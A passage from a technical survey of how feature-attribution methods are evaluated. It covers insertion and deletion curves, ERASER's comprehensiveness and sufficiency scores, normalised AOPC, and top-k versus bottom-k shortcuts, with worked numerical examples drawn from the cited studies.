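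The choice of which model output to plot may matter less than which one the attribution explains. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that attribution methods performed consistently whether it measured changes in logits or in probabilities. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) computed attributions for the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same word, and the resulting rankings of the prompt's words had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62. It therefore makes sense to plot the quantity that the attribution explains, because a poor score may otherwise come from the mismatch.

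### When outputs can rise as well as fall

A classifier's probability for its predicted class usually starts high and ends near zero as the image disappears. Hama and colleagues extend the tests to regression, where a model predicts a quantity such as a house price. The reference input is often another real data point, so the tester replaces the features of one house with those of another, one by one. The predicted price can both rise and fall as this happens, and the two houses may even have the same price.

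Suppose the four replacements change an output of 1.0 by +0.4, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, so that it ends at 1.0 again. Hama and colleagues sort the features by signed effect. Their insertion test starts with the replacement that should raise the output most, which gives 1.0, 1.4, 1.5, 1.3 and 1.0. Their deletion test starts with the one that should lower it most, which gives 1.0, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0. They draw a straight line between the end points and measure the area between the line and the curve. Here the gaps sum to 1.2 in both tests. Sorting by absolute size would give an insertion total of only 0.4. DEEL's documentation likewise advises against taking absolute values of image attributions before computing the scores.

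If the effects add up, a random order scores zero on average against the straight line. Interactions change this average, which is −0.83 for insertion in the model that needs both features. Hama and colleagues prove that the sum of the insertion and deletion areas averages zero under random ordering whatever the interactions, so the sum is a safer basis for comparison than either area alone.

They tested this on a neural network that predicts house prices in Bangalore from 38 features. For each of 391 houses, they chose a reference house that was similar overall but differed in at least 12 features and had a very different predicted price. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, scored 0.628 on insertion and 0.423 on deletion. Integrated gradients scored 0.572 and 0.422. It used 500 points along its path, while Kernel SHAP used 120,000 samples. Plain gradients scored below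 the random order on both tests.

In a second experiment, a network predicted a mass from 16 features of electron collisions at the physics laboratory CERN, and the results depended heavily on the reference inputs. Across 2,000 collisions, the correlation between Kernel SHAP's insertion and deletion areas was 0.82 when the references were similar collisions, but −0.28 when they were chosen at random. With random references, random orders scored about +3.8 on insertion and −3.8 on deletion, which cancel as the proof predicts. Kernel SHAP's insertion area was also much larger than its deletion area, 30.4 against 11.8. Hama and colleagues explain that the predicted masses were never negative, so the curve could not fall as far as it could rise.

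One randomly chosen pair had an insertion area of more than 150 GeV, although every real mass in the data was between 2 and 110 GeV. The network had given extreme outputs for artificial mixtures of two distant collisions, and both attribution methods had correctly identified the features responsible. The high score accurately reflected the model's behaviour, but on collisions that don't occur in the data.

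## Comprehensiveness and sufficiency: five cut-offs for text

For text, researchers usually report two scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) gave them their usual form in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven English datasets with tasks such as classifying film reviews and checking claims against Wikipedia. In every dataset, people have marked the passages, called rationales, that support the correct answer. The average text length in a dataset ranges from 16 to 4,761 tokens (words or pieces of words).

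### Removing the rationale, or keeping only the rationale

Let m(x) be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the text x. If r is a rationale and x∖r is the text without it, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)
sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without it, and low sufficiency, because the rationale alone gives nearly the same output as the whole text. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident after the tester removed the rationale.

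In the four-feature example, suppose the rationale is features 1 and 2. Removing them leaves an output of 0.3, so comprehensiveness is 0.7. Keeping only those two gives an output of 0.7, so sufficiency is 0.3.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency, like the deletion and insertion scores, can disagree when features interact. Suppose a model outputs 0.5 if feature 1 or feature 2 is present, plus another 0.5 if features 3 and 4 are both present. Feature 1 alone has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.5. Feature 3 alone has a comprehensiveness of 0.5 and a sufficiency of 1.0. Feature 3 is therefore the better rationale by comprehensiveness but the worse one by sufficiency.

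Some papers reverse the direction of sufficiency, so that higher is better. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, subtract the drop in probability from 1. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* ignores probabilities and counts how often the predicted class stays the same when only the top features remain.

### Turning scores into sets of tokens

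An attribution gives every token a score, but comprehensiveness and sufficiency are computed for a set of tokens. DeYoung and colleagues' simplest solution is to take the k highest-scoring tokens, where k is the average number of tokens that people marked per text in that dataset. This takes only three model calls per text. But the result depends on a single threshold, and a model may use more or less of the text than people do.

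They therefore also use five cut-offs: the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Each set contains the previous one. With r₀ as the empty set and r₁ to r₅ as the five sets, the combined score is

AOPC comprehensiveness = 1/6 × Σ [m(x) − m(x∖r_k)], summed over k = 0, …, 5

They define the combined sufficiency score analogously. Using percentages makes the cut-offs comparable between short and long texts.

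Computing both measures at the five cut-offs takes 11 model calls: one on the whole text, five without the top tokens and five with only the top tokens. Including the empty text in the sufficiency average adds one more. The film reviews average 774 tokens, so removing one token at a time in both orders would take 1,548 calls.

The cut-offs are unevenly spaced, and three of the five are at or below 10% of the text. This gives the start of the curve much more weight than Samek and colleagues' equal steps do. If contributions are additive, a token's effect on the score is proportional to the number of cut-offs that include it. The table compares ERASER's cut-offs with five evenly spaced ones.

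| Token's place in the ranking | Included by how many of 1, 5, 10, 20, 50% | Included by how many of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 5 | 5 |
| 1–5% | 4 | 5 |
| 5–10% | 3 | 5 |
| 10–20% | 2 | 4 |
| 20–30% | 1 | 3 |
| 30–40% | 1 | 2 |
| 40–50% | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom half | 0 | 0 |

The spacing of the cut-offs can change which attribution scores better. Suppose the output for a 100-token text depends on two tokens worth 0.5 each. One attribution ranks them 1st and 40th, and another ranks them 15th and 16th. With ERASER's cut-offs, the first attribution scores better, by 0.50 to 0.33. With the even cut-offs, the second does, by 0.67 to 0.58. Emphasising the top-ranked tokens makes sense if a few words decide the prediction, but neither spacing is correct in general. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the even cut-offs, and saves computation by testing only 200 randomly chosen texts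 per dataset.

In a short text, different cut-offs can select the same tokens. The top 1% and the top 5% of a 16-token text are both less than one token, so if the tester rounds up, both cut-offs select the same token and the average counts it twice. ferret, a software library for testing explanations of text models, skips a cut-off that selects the same tokens as the one before and takes the mean of the rest, without the k = 0 term. In the four-feature example, rounding up makes the first four cut-offs select feature 1 and the last select features 1 and 2. For this ranking, DeYoung and colleagues' formula gives a comprehensiveness of 0.38 and ferret's rule gives 0.55.

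### The first ERASER scores

DeYoung and colleagues compared scores from LIME, gradients and attention weights, which set how much each word counts when a network combines them. Most of their models were built on BERT, an early language model from Google. They also averaged ten runs with random scores. The table gives comprehensiveness followed by sufficiency for three of the datasets. The task in FEVER is to check claims against Wikipedia text, and the task in e-SNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

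| Scores | Film reviews | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.437 / 0.389 |
| Gradients | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.180 / 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.105 / 0.583 |
| Random | 0.058 / 0.330 | 0.034 / 0.122 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. It computes its scores by removing words, which gives it the same kind of advantage in a removal test as Shapley values have. Attention scores were plausible but not very faithful. They agreed best with the human annotations on five datasets, but they hardly beat random scores on FEVER, and their sufficiency on e-SNLI was worse than random.

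The random row also shows how much the scores vary between datasets. Random scores achieve a sufficiency of 0.33 on film reviews, which would beat every method on e-SNLI. On the two datasets with the longest texts, DeYoung and colleagues could not run BERT and used a weaker model, and no method's comprehensiveness exceeded 0.046.

### Correcting for the empty input

Carton and colleagues showed that a model's default prediction can distort both measures. They trained a model to detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, and it predicted "no attack" for an empty input. So for a harmless comment, even an empty rationale looks perfectly sufficient, and every rationale scores low on comprehensiveness.

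Their correction divides comprehensiveness by the difference between the model's output for the full text and its output for the empty text. For sufficiency, it divides the drop in output by the same difference and subtracts the result from 1. This takes one extra model call. On FEVER, human rationales had seemed more comprehensive for refuted claims than for supported ones, but the gap disappeared after the correction, so it had come from the model's default. A similar gap between negative and positive film reviews remained.

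*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides comprehensiveness by the original probability instead. This adjusts for the model's confidence but not for its default prediction. For example, if a two-class model outputs 0.9 for the full text and 0.5 for an empty one, removing everything scores 0.44 by this method but 1 by Carton and colleagues' method.

### Why the reachable scores differ

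Correcting for the empty input still doesn't make models comparable. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) shows this with four small models that all output 1 with every feature present and 0 with none. One has the same contributions as the four-feature example, and another relies mostly on a single feature. The other two divide the features into pairs worth 0.7 and 0.3. In one, the output includes a pair's value if at least one of its features is present, and in the other, only if both are.

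The table gives the lowest and highest AOPC that any removal order can reach, and the average over all orders. It uses Samek and colleagues' formula. Edin and colleagues leave out the k = 0 term, so their values are a quarter higher.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Random order | Random order, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Contributions 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
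| Pairs, either feature suffices | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pairs, both features needed | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A perfect attribution scores 0.60 on the first model and 0.72 on the second, only because the second model relies on fewer features. Interactions between features affect the score even more. When either feature is enough on its own, no order can score as well as 0.50, but when both are needed, every order scores better than that.

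The highest reachable AOPC differs just as much between trained language models. Edin and colleagues tested every removal order on 339 short Yelp reviews with six models. The highest reachable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for a version of RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) trained on film reviews, and about 0.8 for a version of BERT trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would therefore be nearly perfect for the RoBERTa model but mediocre for the BERT model. Within each model, the limit also varied between reviews.

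Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine learning venues that compare AOPC across models. Some propose architectures or training methods meant to make models easier to explain, and others examine how well explanations work on unfamiliar data. A training method can raise AOPC by making the model rely on fewer words, even if the attributions are no more accurate. Edin and colleagues did not rerun the eleven studies, so we don't know which of the studies' conclusions would change.

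### The normalised score

Edin and colleagues' solution is to rescale each score between its limits:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The formula printed in the paper subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but its algorithm correctly subtracts the lowest. In the four-feature example, removing the features in the order 2, 1, 3, 4 gives drops of 0, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so AOPC is 0.58. The normalised score is (0.58 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.9. Edin and colleagues compute comprehensiveness by removing the most relevant features first and sufficiency by removing the least relevant first, so the same two limits apply to both. A perfect attribution has a normalised comprehensiveness of 1 and sufficiency of 0.

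The last column of the table shows that a random order has an average normalised score of 0.33 when either feature suffices and 0.67 when both are needed. A score of 0.5 is therefore better than chance for one model and worse than chance for the other. Normalising gives models the same best and worst scores but not the same random baseline, so comparisons between models should also report each model's baseline.

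### What normalising costs

The exact version scores all N! orders of N features, which is 24 orders for the example. Edin and colleagues used it on texts with up to twelve features, and twelve features have 479 million orders. Twelve features can form only 4,096 different inputs, though, so storing the model's output for each input would avoid nearly all of the model calls.

For longer texts, beam search can approximate the limits. It builds orders one feature at a time, and after each addition keeps only the B best partial orders. A second run looks for the worst order in the same way. Together the two runs take about B × N² model calls for N features. With B = 5 and 100 features, that is 50,000 calls, compared with 101 for an ordinary AOPC curve. The 50,000 calls took about a minute on an A100 graphics processor with BERT, which has 110 million parameters, and a 512-token text took about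 ten minutes. At a minute each, a thousand texts would take 17 hours. The limits don't depend on the attribution, so one search per text is enough for all the attribution methods tested on that model.

To choose B, Edin and colleagues start at 1 and double it until the limits stop changing. Five was enough for four of their five long-text datasets, but AG-News, a collection of news items, needed 1,000, which means about 1.4 million calls for a typical item of 37 words. They suspect that some words in these texts matter only when removed together, so a narrow search discards the right combinations too early. If the search is too narrow, it underestimates the range, and a good attribution can score above 1.

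The limits apply to curves that remove every token. A score from ERASER's five cut-offs has different limits, so a tester who wants to use limits must either trace the full curve or search for new limits for the five cut-offs.

### Which rankings changed

Edin and colleagues compared the rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation for models ranked by comprehensiveness was 0.25 on AG-News and between 0.71 and 0.93 on the other four long-text datasets. For those ranked by sufficiency, it was below 0.5 on two datasets. The rankings of attribution methods changed less, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.99.

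Normalisation sometimes completely reversed the order of the models. On SNLI, the dataset from which e-SNLI comes, integrated gradients had comprehensiveness scores of 0.32, 0.55 and 0.56 on three models. After normalisation, the same models scored 0.71, 0.66 and 0.62. With LIME, the lowest-scoring model rose only to second place.

Normalisation made a bigger difference on short texts. Edin and colleagues think this is because models use only a few words of a long text, so most removals have no effect. This pushes the scores and their limits towards 0 or 1 and leaves less for normalisation to correct.

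Large differences between models can remain after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX, an attribution method designed for transformer networks, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues suggest that attribution methods' assumptions may fit RoBERTa's internal workings less well, but they haven't tested this. A difference in random baselines, like the one between the two paired models in the table, could also explain part of the gap.

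The choice of fill-in also affects these scores. GPT-2, an early text-generating model, has no mask token to replace removed words, so Edin and colleagues used its end-of-text token. GPT-2's sufficiency on SNLI was 0.56 for all three attribution methods they tested. They suspect that putting this token in the middle of a sentence changed the output even when the replaced words were unimportant.

### When normalising is unnecessary

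When two attribution methods explain the same model on the same input, both scores have the same limits. Normalisation subtracts the same number from each score and divides by the same positive number, so it can't change which score is higher. A tester who only wants to know which method is better on that input can skip normalisation.

Normalisation can change which method ranks higher when scores are averaged over inputs, because each input has its own limits. Suppose one input has limits of 0.40 and 0.60 and another has limits of 0.28 and 0.72, as in the first two rows of the earlier table of limits. Method P scores 0.60 and 0.50 on them, and method Q scores 0.46 and 0.72. Q has the higher average AOPC, 0.59 against 0.55. After normalisation, P's scores are 1.0 and 0.5 and Q's are 0.3 and 1.0, so P has the higher average, 0.75 against 0.65. The raw average gives more weight to inputs with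 a wide range of possible scores, while the normalised average weights all inputs equally.

Edin and colleagues consider normalisation unnecessary for ranking attribution methods on one model and dataset, although they say they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions. The raw average may even be better when some inputs have a very narrow range. If all four features contribute equally, the range is zero and the normalised score is undefined. If they contribute almost equally, normalising turns tiny differences in the output into large differences in the score.

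## Testing only the most and least important features

To save computation, some researchers run the model only after removing the most influential features and after removing the least influential ones, rather than computing a full curve. Nauta and colleagues describe this shortcut.

### Three model calls per input

The tester chooses a number k and runs the model on three versions of the input: the original x, a version without the k highest-scored features, and a version without the k lowest-scored features. This gives two drops:

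top drop = f(x) − f(x without the top k)
bottom drop = f(x) − f(x without the bottom k)

A good ranking should produce a large top drop and a small bottom drop, so the tester measures the gap between them. In the four-feature example with the correct ranking and k = 2, removing features 1 and 2 lowers the output from 1.0 to 0.3, a drop of 0.7. Removing features 3 and 4 instead lowers it from 1.0 to 0.7, a drop of 0.3. The gap is 0.4.

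The top drop is a point on the most relevant first (MoRF) curve, and the bottom drop is a point on the least relevant first (LeRF) curve. The gap is therefore the vertical distance between the two curves at step k. In the example, this distance is 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0 at the five steps. Its average, 0.20, is the area between the curves, the quantity that Schulz and colleagues measured.

As with the area between the curves, a random ranking scores zero on average. The value of k should be at most half the number of features, because otherwise the two sets overlap.

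For a thousand images of 224 by 224 pixels, the test takes 3,000 model calls, compared with about 100 million for both full curves. Testing another attribution method on the same images takes 2,000 more, because the tester can reuse the model's outputs for the original images.

### Erasing parts of a digit

In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced the attribution method DeepLIFT and ran an early test of this kind on it. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, such as a blank image, and passes the differences back to the pixels. For the test, they erased pixels to try to turn one handwritten digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6.

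They computed each pixel's score for the original digit and subtracted its score for the target digit, so a pixel that supports both digits equally gets zero. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), and measured how much this changed the log-odds between the two digits. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the two digits' probabilities, which equals the difference between their logits.

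Nauta and colleagues note that researchers often cite this test as a source for incremental deletion. But the test compares only the original image with the final one, so it needs two model calls per image instead of the 785 needed for a full curve.

Across 1,000 images, the main version of DeepLIFT shifted the log-odds further than the other methods that work backwards through the network. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradients multiplied by the input, and guided backpropagation did poorly.

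Erasing pixels works unusually well for digits because an erased stroke looks like the blank background. An 8 without its left side looks much like a real 3. But erasing can't add strokes, so the test could not turn a 3 into an 8. Methods may also erase different numbers of pixels, since 157 is only an upper limit. A method that gives few pixels a positive difference erases fewer of them, which may partly explain a smaller shift.

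Schwab and Karlen (2019) used the same design in *CXPlain*, one of three papers that Nauta and colleagues cite for the shortcut. CXPlain trains a second model to predict how much masking each part of an input would raise the first model's error. Schwab and Karlen masked the highest-scored 10% of pixels in 100 images of 8s and 3s, and the highest-scored 30% in 100 photographs of gorillas and zebras. They measured the fall in log-odds but didn't mask the lowest-scored pixels, so they ran only half of the top-k and bottom-k test.

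On the digits, CXPlain was competitive with the best existing method, DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values. On the photographs, it beat the best existing method, LIME (p < 0.01). Simple gradients and integrated gradients did relatively poorly on both. Like LIME, CXPlain learns from masking, which gives both methods an advantage in a removal test.

Schwab and Karlen also converted every method's scores to absolute values. If they used these values to choose which pixels to mask, methods that give negative scores to evidence against the predicted class were at a disadvantage. Masking a pixel with a large negative score should raise the log-odds, which would count against the method even though the score was correct.

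The shortcut saved little computation here. Schwab and Karlen reduced all the heatmaps to a 14 by 14 grid, so a full curve would have taken 197 model calls per image. LIME and SHAP each used 10,000 altered copies of an image to explain it, so the full curve would have added only about 2% to either method's calls.

### Removing training examples instead of features

Nauta and colleagues also cite *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020), but the main removal test in that paper removed training examples rather than input features. Han and colleagues studied influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if a particular example had been missing from the training data. To check the estimates, they removed a group of examples, retrained the model, and measured its confidence in the original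 prediction.

They used BERT models trained on 10,000 examples for each of two tasks: judging the sentiment of a sentence, and judging whether one sentence follows from another (inference). For each test input, they removed 10% of the training examples in four ways. The table gives the average change in confidence over five random seeds.

| Training examples removed | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
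| Most positive influence | −6.00% | −11.62% |
| Most negative influence | +0.17% | +2.01% |
| Influence nearest zero | −1.30% | +1.01% |
| Random | −1.67% | +0.13% |

These results are evidence about influence functions, so we can't use them to judge whether any feature attribution is accurate. But the design's use of a random group is worth copying. On the sentiment task, removing the examples with almost no influence lowered confidence by 1.30%, and removing a random 10% of the data lowered it by about the same amount. Without the random group, the 1.30% drop might suggest that the low-influence examples mattered.

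Han and colleagues also separated examples with negative influence from examples with almost none. Signed feature attributions need the same distinction, because the lowest-scored features may be the strongest evidence against the prediction. Suppose four features contribute 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, for an output of 0.8. With k = 1, removing the top feature lowers the output by 0.5. If "bottom" means the lowest score, removing the bottom feature raises the output by 0.2, so the bottom drop is −0.2 and the gap is 0.7. If "bottom" means the score nearest zero, the bottom drop is 0.1 and the gap is only 0.4, although the ranking is correct in both cases.

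In another experiment, Han and colleagues removed the input word with the highest, lowest or median gradient-based score and measured how much the list of the most influential training examples changed. On the inference task, 79.3% of the top 0.1% of examples stayed the same after removing the median word, compared with 46.0% for the highest-scored word and only 33.0% for the lowest-scored word. By this measure, the lowest-scored word was the most important of the three, so it would be a poor choice for a group of features that are supposed not to matter.

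### Masking words in dementia transcripts

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, tested attributions for models that detect dementia from speech by removing fixed shares of the top-ranked words. They used transcripts of 48 people describing a picture, half of whom had dementia, and compared three models built on BERT. One, DAPF, adds a sentence about the patient that ends with a missing word, the diagnosis, and predicts that word. The other two are ordinary classifiers, one of which receives the same added sentence.

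They scored the tokens with integrated gradients, masked those that most strongly supported a dementia diagnosis, and measured the drop in the predicted probability of dementia. They tested five shares of tokens between 5% and 50%. The table gives the results for three of these shares, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Top 5% masked | Top 20% masked | Top 50% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
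| DAPF | 0.008 | 0.006 | −0.032 |
| Classifier | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Classifier with added sentence | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.026 |

DAPF was slightly more accurate than the classifiers, but masking the words that supposedly supported its diagnosis barely changed its output. When half of the tokens were missing, its predicted probability of dementia went up. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde conclude that DAPF's attributions are less faithful than those of the classifiers. The drops in the table are weak evidence for this, because the classifiers' standard deviations across training runs were about as large as their drops, or larger.

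The insertion test gave a clearer result. Restoring the top 50% of tokens raised the probability of dementia by 0.12 for both classifiers and lowered it by 0.09 for DAPF. However, the paper defines insertion as masking the selected tokens and then restoring them. This compares the same two inputs as the deletion test, so both tests should give the same number. They don't, so the insertion test probably started from a transcript with more tokens masked.

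Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde did not mask low-scoring or random tokens for comparison. They warn that masking large parts of a transcript creates unusual inputs, and treat the 50% level as a stress test. Without a comparison, DAPF's result of −0.032 is hard to interpret. The attribution would be better than chance if masking a random half of the tokens gave −0.10, but worse if it gave 0. The whole study took about 2.5 hours on a laptop, so they could have tested a few random sets.

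The sign of the scores matters a lot. When they ranked the tokens by absolute score instead, masking the top 50% gave drops of −0.18 for DAPF, −0.33 for the classifier and −0.39 for the classifier with the added sentence. The last had the largest drops in the table above but the worst result here. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde explain that many of the tokens with the largest absolute scores were evidence against dementia, so masking them made dementia look more likely.

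### Rankings that look the same

In *RecoNet*, the third paper that Nauta and colleagues cite for the shortcut, Fusco, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) built a recommender system that also ranks the films and personal details that led to each recommendation. They report that significance tests showed these features to be highly relevant to the system's decisions. They also compared the rankings with LIME's, which took about a thousand times longer to compute.

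Removing features is simpler in RecoNet than in an image classifier. RecoNet represents a user as the average of the vectors for that user's films and attributes, so the tester can leave one out of the average without choosing a replacement value. Training also hides some of each user's films, so incomplete histories are not new to the model. But training rarely hides many films at once, so removing a large number would still produce an input unlike most of the training data.

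In one example, Fusco and colleagues list the top twelve features according to RecoNet and according to LIME. Both lists start with *Pulp Fiction*, *The Usual Suspects* and *The Sixth Sense*. The order differs from fourth place on, but the top ten contain the same features. A test with k = 3 or k = 10 would therefore remove the same features for both methods and give them the same top drop. With k = 5, the two sets would differ by one film.

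Ties like this also occur in the four-feature example. The table compares five rankings and leaves out the gap at k = 3 because the top three and bottom three features overlap.

| Order | AOPC | Top drop, k = 1 | Top drop, k = 2 | Top drop, k = 3 | Gap, k = 1 | Gap, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 0.58 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
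| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.58 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1, 4, 2, 3 | 0.54 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1, 4 | 0.54 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Random, on average | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

At k = 2, the result depends only on which two features come first, so the orders 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 3, 4 get the same result. Their full curves differ, with an AOPC of 0.60 for the first order and 0.58 for the second. There are six possible pairs of features, so the 24 orders can have at most six different results at k = 2.

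The orders 1, 4, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 1, 4 have the same AOPC, 0.54. If only the top drop is measured, as in *CXPlain*, the first order scores higher at k = 1 (0.4 against 0.3) and the second scores higher at k = 3 (0.9 against 0.8). Subtracting the bottom drop removes the difference at k = 1, because the lowest-ranked feature is worth 0.2 in the first order and 0.1 in the second, which gives both a gap of 0.2.

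Using both drops doesn't always prevent such reversals. The orders 2, 1, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 2, 4 both have an AOPC of 0.58. At k = 1, the order 1, 3, 2, 4 has the larger gap (0.3 against 0.2), but at k = 2, the order 2, 1, 3, 4 does (0.4 against 0.2). A researcher who could choose k after seeing the results could make either order score higher.

Small values of k are especially risky when features interact. In the earlier model where either feature 1 or feature 2 is enough, removing any single feature has no effect, so every ranking has a gap of zero at k = 1. At k = 2, the correct order 1, 2, 3, 4 has a gap of 1, but 1, 3, 4, 2 still has a gap of zero. The test misses features that can substitute for each other unless k is large enough to remove all of them together.

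### Removing or keeping the whole explanation

Some explanations are a set of features without a ranking, such as an outlined part of an image. Nauta and colleagues describe two checks for these. The deletion check removes all the features in the explanation at once, which should change the model's decision or greatly reduce its confidence. The preservation check keeps those features and removes everything else, which should leave the output about the same. DeYoung and colleagues measure the same two effects as drops in probability, which they call comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

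In the top-k and bottom-k test, the tester chooses how many features to remove, while in these checks the explanation determines the number. Suppose the model's decision changes when the output falls below 0.5. An explanation made up of features 1 and 2 passes both checks, because deleting those features gives an output of 0.3 and keeping only them gives 0.7. An explanation made up of only feature 1 fails both, because deleting it gives 0.6 and keeping only it gives 0.4.

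The preservation check tests the same input as removing the bottom k features only if the explanation contains all the other features. In the four-feature example, keeping features 1 and 2 is the same as removing the bottom two. But for an explanation of ten pixels, the preservation check removes nearly the whole image, while the bottom-k test with k = 10 removes almost nothing, so the two results can be very different.

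An explanation that includes the entire input passes both checks easily. Nauta and colleagues give the example of an explanation that highlights a full image, which contains everything needed for the output but probably has the wrong importance scores. The checks are therefore only useful for comparing explanations of similar size. As with full curves, Nauta and colleagues recommend comparing against random deletions.

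In *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023) use a classifier with two features, x and y, to show how a fill-in can make such a check misleading. Setting y to zero lowers the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 50%, which makes y look essential even though x alone would be enough to reconstruct the original points. Accuracy falls because the altered points lie in a region without training data, where the classifier's boundary is largely arbitrary.

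Their solution is to select a fixed number of patches, such as four blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, and train one generative model to rebuild the image from the patches and another to rebuild it from the rest. If the patches are well chosen, the original classifier should make its original prediction on the first rebuilt image but not on the second. This gives the classifier more natural inputs, but the generative models also learn to produce images that the classifier labels correctly, so a high score may partly reflect what they have learned.

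### When three calls are enough

The shortcut suits explanations that show people only k features. If a bank gives a rejected applicant four reasons, the order of the remaining features doesn't matter to them, and the tester can set k to four. If the bank lists the reasons in order of importance, the tester should also try smaller values of k, because a test at k = 4 ignores the order within the four. The preservation check shows whether the four reasons are enough to produce the decision.

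Testing only these features is also enough to show that an attribution method beats random ranking. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 0.3 across inputs. With 100 inputs, the standard error of the mean is 0.03, so a mean gap of 0.1 is more than three standard errors above zero. A method can still beat random ranking when its mean gap is close to zero. For example, at k = 2, the orders 1, 4, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 1, 4 both have a gap of zero, but their AOPC is better than random.

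Comparing two methods at one k is more reliable when the difference is large, but the full curves could still rank the methods differently. Suppose the output never rises as the tester removes features. If the top drop in the four-feature example is 0.7 at k = 2, the drops at the five steps sum to between 0 + 0 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 1.0 and 0 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 1.0 + 1.0, so the AOPC is between 0.48 and 0.68. If the top drop is 0.3, the AOPC is between 0.32 and 0.52, which overlaps the first range.

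These ranges overlap slightly, even though 0.7 and 0.3 are the largest and smallest possible top drops at k = 2. Curves rarely take such extreme shapes, so a difference of this size is still good evidence. A difference of 0.02 at one k is not good evidence, and a tester who wants to compare full rankings that closely should sample points along the whole curve.

### Choosing k and the comparison sets

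The tester should fix k before seeing any results, because the choice of k alone can decide the winner, as it does between 2, 1, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 2, 4. The tester should also decide in advance whether "bottom" means the lowest scores or the scores nearest zero. The lowest scores are better for testing whether the attribution identifies evidence against the prediction, and the scores nearest zero are better for testing whether it identifies irrelevant features.

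Each additional value of k takes only two more calls, so it is practical to report several. DAPF's drop changed from 0.008 at 5% to −0.032 at 50%, and reporting only one of these would have hidden the change of sign. An average can hide it too, so it's best to show the separate results as well as averaging them, as ERASER does across its five cut-offs.

Random sets of the same size help explain where the gap comes from. Suppose the top drop is 0.5 and the bottom drop is 0.1, so the gap is 0.4. If random sets cause an average drop of 0.1, the top-ranked features are more important than random ones, but the bottom-ranked features are no less important than random ones. If random sets cause an average drop of 0.5, the top-ranked features are no more important than random ones, and the attribution is only useful for identifying unimportant features.

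One random set per input may not be enough, particularly when there are few inputs. In the four-feature example, a random pair has a one in six chance of being features 1 and 2, which would make the random drop as large as the best possible one. For images, moving the attribution's mask to a random position is probably a fairer comparison than scattering the same number of pixels, because it distorts the image much as the original mask does.

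With three values of k and five random sets for each, the test takes 22 model calls per input: one for the original, six for the top and bottom sets, and 15 for the random sets. Each additional attribution method takes six more if it uses the same random sets. Tracing both full curves on a 14 by 14 grid would take 392 calls for the first method.

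## Estimating the whole area from a few model calls

The top-k and bottom-k test saves model calls by measuring something other than the area under the curve. A tester who wants the area itself can estimate it from a sample of points on the curve, because the area is an average of the curve's heights. The tester can measure these points in any order, since restoring the top 20,000 pixels takes one model call whether or not the tester has already tried the top 19,999.

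### Random steps

Møller and colleagues define the insertion score as the mean height of the curve over steps 1 to d, leaving out the empty input. To estimate it, they draw n different steps at random, run the model only at those steps, and average the outputs.

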